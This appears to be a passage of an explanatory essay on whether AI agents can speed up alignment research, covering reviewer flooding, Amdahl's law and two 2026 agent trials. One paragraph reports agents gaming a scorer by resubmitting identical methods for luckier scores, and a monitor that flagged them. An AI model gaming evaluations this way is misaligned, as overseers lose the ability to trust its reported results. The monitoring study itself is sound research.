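Large amounts of research also have to get past reviewers. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same submissions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

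In a hypothetical field, such reviewers judge 100 papers a year, of which 20 are good. They accept 90% of the good papers and 10% of the bad ones, or 18 good papers and 8 bad ones. If AI agents add 10,000 papers, of which 1% are good, reviewers accepting at the same rates let through 108 good papers and 998 bad ones. The field now accepts six times as many good papers, but the share of accepted papers that are good falls from about two in three to one in ten.

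More reviewing could fix this. If three reviewers judge each paper independently and all have to accept it, 87 good papers and 10 bad ones get through. But if every reviewer wrongly accepts the same bad papers, the extra reviews won't filter them out. At a day per paper, even one round of reviews would take a single person about 40 years. AI reviewers could do the work quickly, but people would need some reason to trust them.

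Flooding is therefore a serious problem mainly where people have to judge a paper's value. If each paper contained a training method that a program could test, researchers could run all 10,000 methods and keep those that worked.

### What a bottleneck does to the gain

Even good automated research may leave something that doesn't speed up. Suppose that a research programme would take people ten years, and that 20% of the time depends on rare insights that AI can't hurry. If AI makes everything else instant, the programme still takes two years, so unlimited help gives at most a fivefold gain. In general, if a share *b* of the time can't speed up and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole programme becomes faster by a factor of

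1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*) / *s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows the overall gain for several values.

| Share of time that doesn't speed up | Rest is 10 times as fast | Rest is 100 times as fast | Rest is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

In the first row, going from ten times as fast to instant raises the overall gain only from 3.6 to 5. An AI that halved the time needed for insights would raise the limit from 5 to 10. Someone who expects insight to be the bottleneck should therefore care much more about the quality of an AI's ideas than about how many copies are running.

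A fivefold speedup would still be enormous, but it may not be enough if research on making AI more capable speeds up more. If only 5% of that research depends on insight, it could speed up by at most twentyfold. Leike named a similar problem as one of the main drawbacks of his plan, because an AI useful for alignment research might speed up other AI research even more.

The 20% isn't necessarily fixed, because running more experiments can lead people to an insight sooner. A model might also produce the insight itself if it makes enough attempts. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of containing the insight, a million attempts will contain it about 100 times. Finding it among the other 999,900 proposals could then become the slow part. The calculation also assumes that people would eventually have had the insight. If they never would, speeding up everything else doesn't finish the programme,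 and the work has to be better than human.

### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

Recent trials show how far AI agents get with each kind of work. The agents had all been post-trained, and most had tools, memory files and many attempts. Their results are evidence about how good alignment research has to be, but not about what conditioning could get from a base model.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested work that programs can score. They used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

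For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could read one another's results. The rules banned training on benchmark data or on the outputs of any stronger model. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

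Chen and colleagues scored each method on each benchmark by how much it closed the gap between the original model and a perfect result. They combined these scores with a geometric mean. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 16% on another scored the square root of 0.64 × 0.16, or 32%. A method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall, so agents couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest one.

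For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the original models in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the agents had changed how the models behave and hadn't just learned to pass particular tests.

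Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

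Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted their ideas without being able to test and improve them, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of three percentage points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better than these 28. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as supporting a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

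The result still supports Leike's point about quantity. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the graphics processor, while a researcher cost $150. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. Sharing results probably helped the agents too. When agents working on sycophancy couldn't read one another's findings, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although this compares only two runs.

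The agents didn't need much originality. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach close to an existing one. Starting agents from a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results. In two extra runs, agents could use only methods that a language model rated as new enough. The winning method did much better than usual in the simulated conversations about power seeking, but worse in those about sycophancy.

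The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported had been flagged. But this cheating was the kind that another AI could catch by reading the agent's reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

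### Agents given unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work that people have to judge. They gave the agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas of language models and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the tabular data given to a model no longer resemble its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

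The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the table paper a 1. The reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions and the writing.

The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed human help only with problems such as a bug in the software that ran them. Before the trial, nine of 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

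The problems began when those hypotheses failed. The agent studying tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small tests. It then argued that no approach of this kind could work, with more than four days left. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a bigger budget probably wouldn't have helped.

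This trial also tested whether checking is easier than producing. The agents regularly sent drafts to another copy of the model for review. The reviewer never recommended acceptance and found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of looking for a better approach. Recognising a weak paper therefore seems to have been easier for the model than writing a strong one. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

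In a repeat of the table experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent found better data but made many of the same mistakes. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for the final experiments and the writing.

The trial covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. The human authors had also spent months on theirs. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the trial. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. Still, reviewer bias or a lack of money can't easily explain two flat rejections with budget left over.

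Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues mention that one of three submitted to a conference workshop in 2025 scored above the acceptance threshold, and that a major language conference accepted a different paper that people had helped prepare. They consider such successes weak evidence because reviewers are inconsistent and developers needn't report rejections.

### Which kinds of alignment work fit each case

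The two main trials used the same underlying model, so differences in the tasks probably explain much of the difference in results. Chen and colleagues' agents received a score after every attempt and used it to choose which methods to keep. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. The table applies this distinction to several kinds of alignment work.

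| Work | How people can check it | Is plenty of human-level work enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a bad behaviour that benchmarks measure | Score it on tests the researcher hasn't seen | Probably, if the benchmarks are good |
| Building and running experiments | Repeat them and inspect the code | Probably |
| Choosing a question, or abandoning a failing approach | Expert judgement, often much later | Only if the AI's judgement is as good as an expert's |
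| Finding dangers that nobody has measured | No benchmark exists yet | Unclear |
| Deciding whether a more capable AI is safe | Argument from indirect evidence | Not unless people can check the argument |

Leike's case fits the first two rows best. Agents may also be able to do such work for models slightly more capable than themselves, which his plan requires. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten behaviours.

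Even measurable work may slow down as failures become harder to observe. Chen and colleagues' agents could test so many methods because each took about half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so each test for them would take days. Waiting for results would then limit progress, as waiting for insight does in the earlier calculation.

Wentworth's case fits the last three rows best, but it isn't mainly an argument that the work has to be better than human. His client would be no better off with a superhuman expert, whose answers would be even harder to understand. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial also fell short of good human researchers. An AI that chose experiments as good as those in the two original papers would have passed that test without being superhuman.

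Alignment research more plausibly needs better-than-human work once the systems to be aligned are smarter than people. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike as saying that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman. His plan requires the first automated researchers only to help build and check slightly better ones, not to solve the problem of aligning superhuman models. Each step then depends on someone being able to tell whether the previous step worked.
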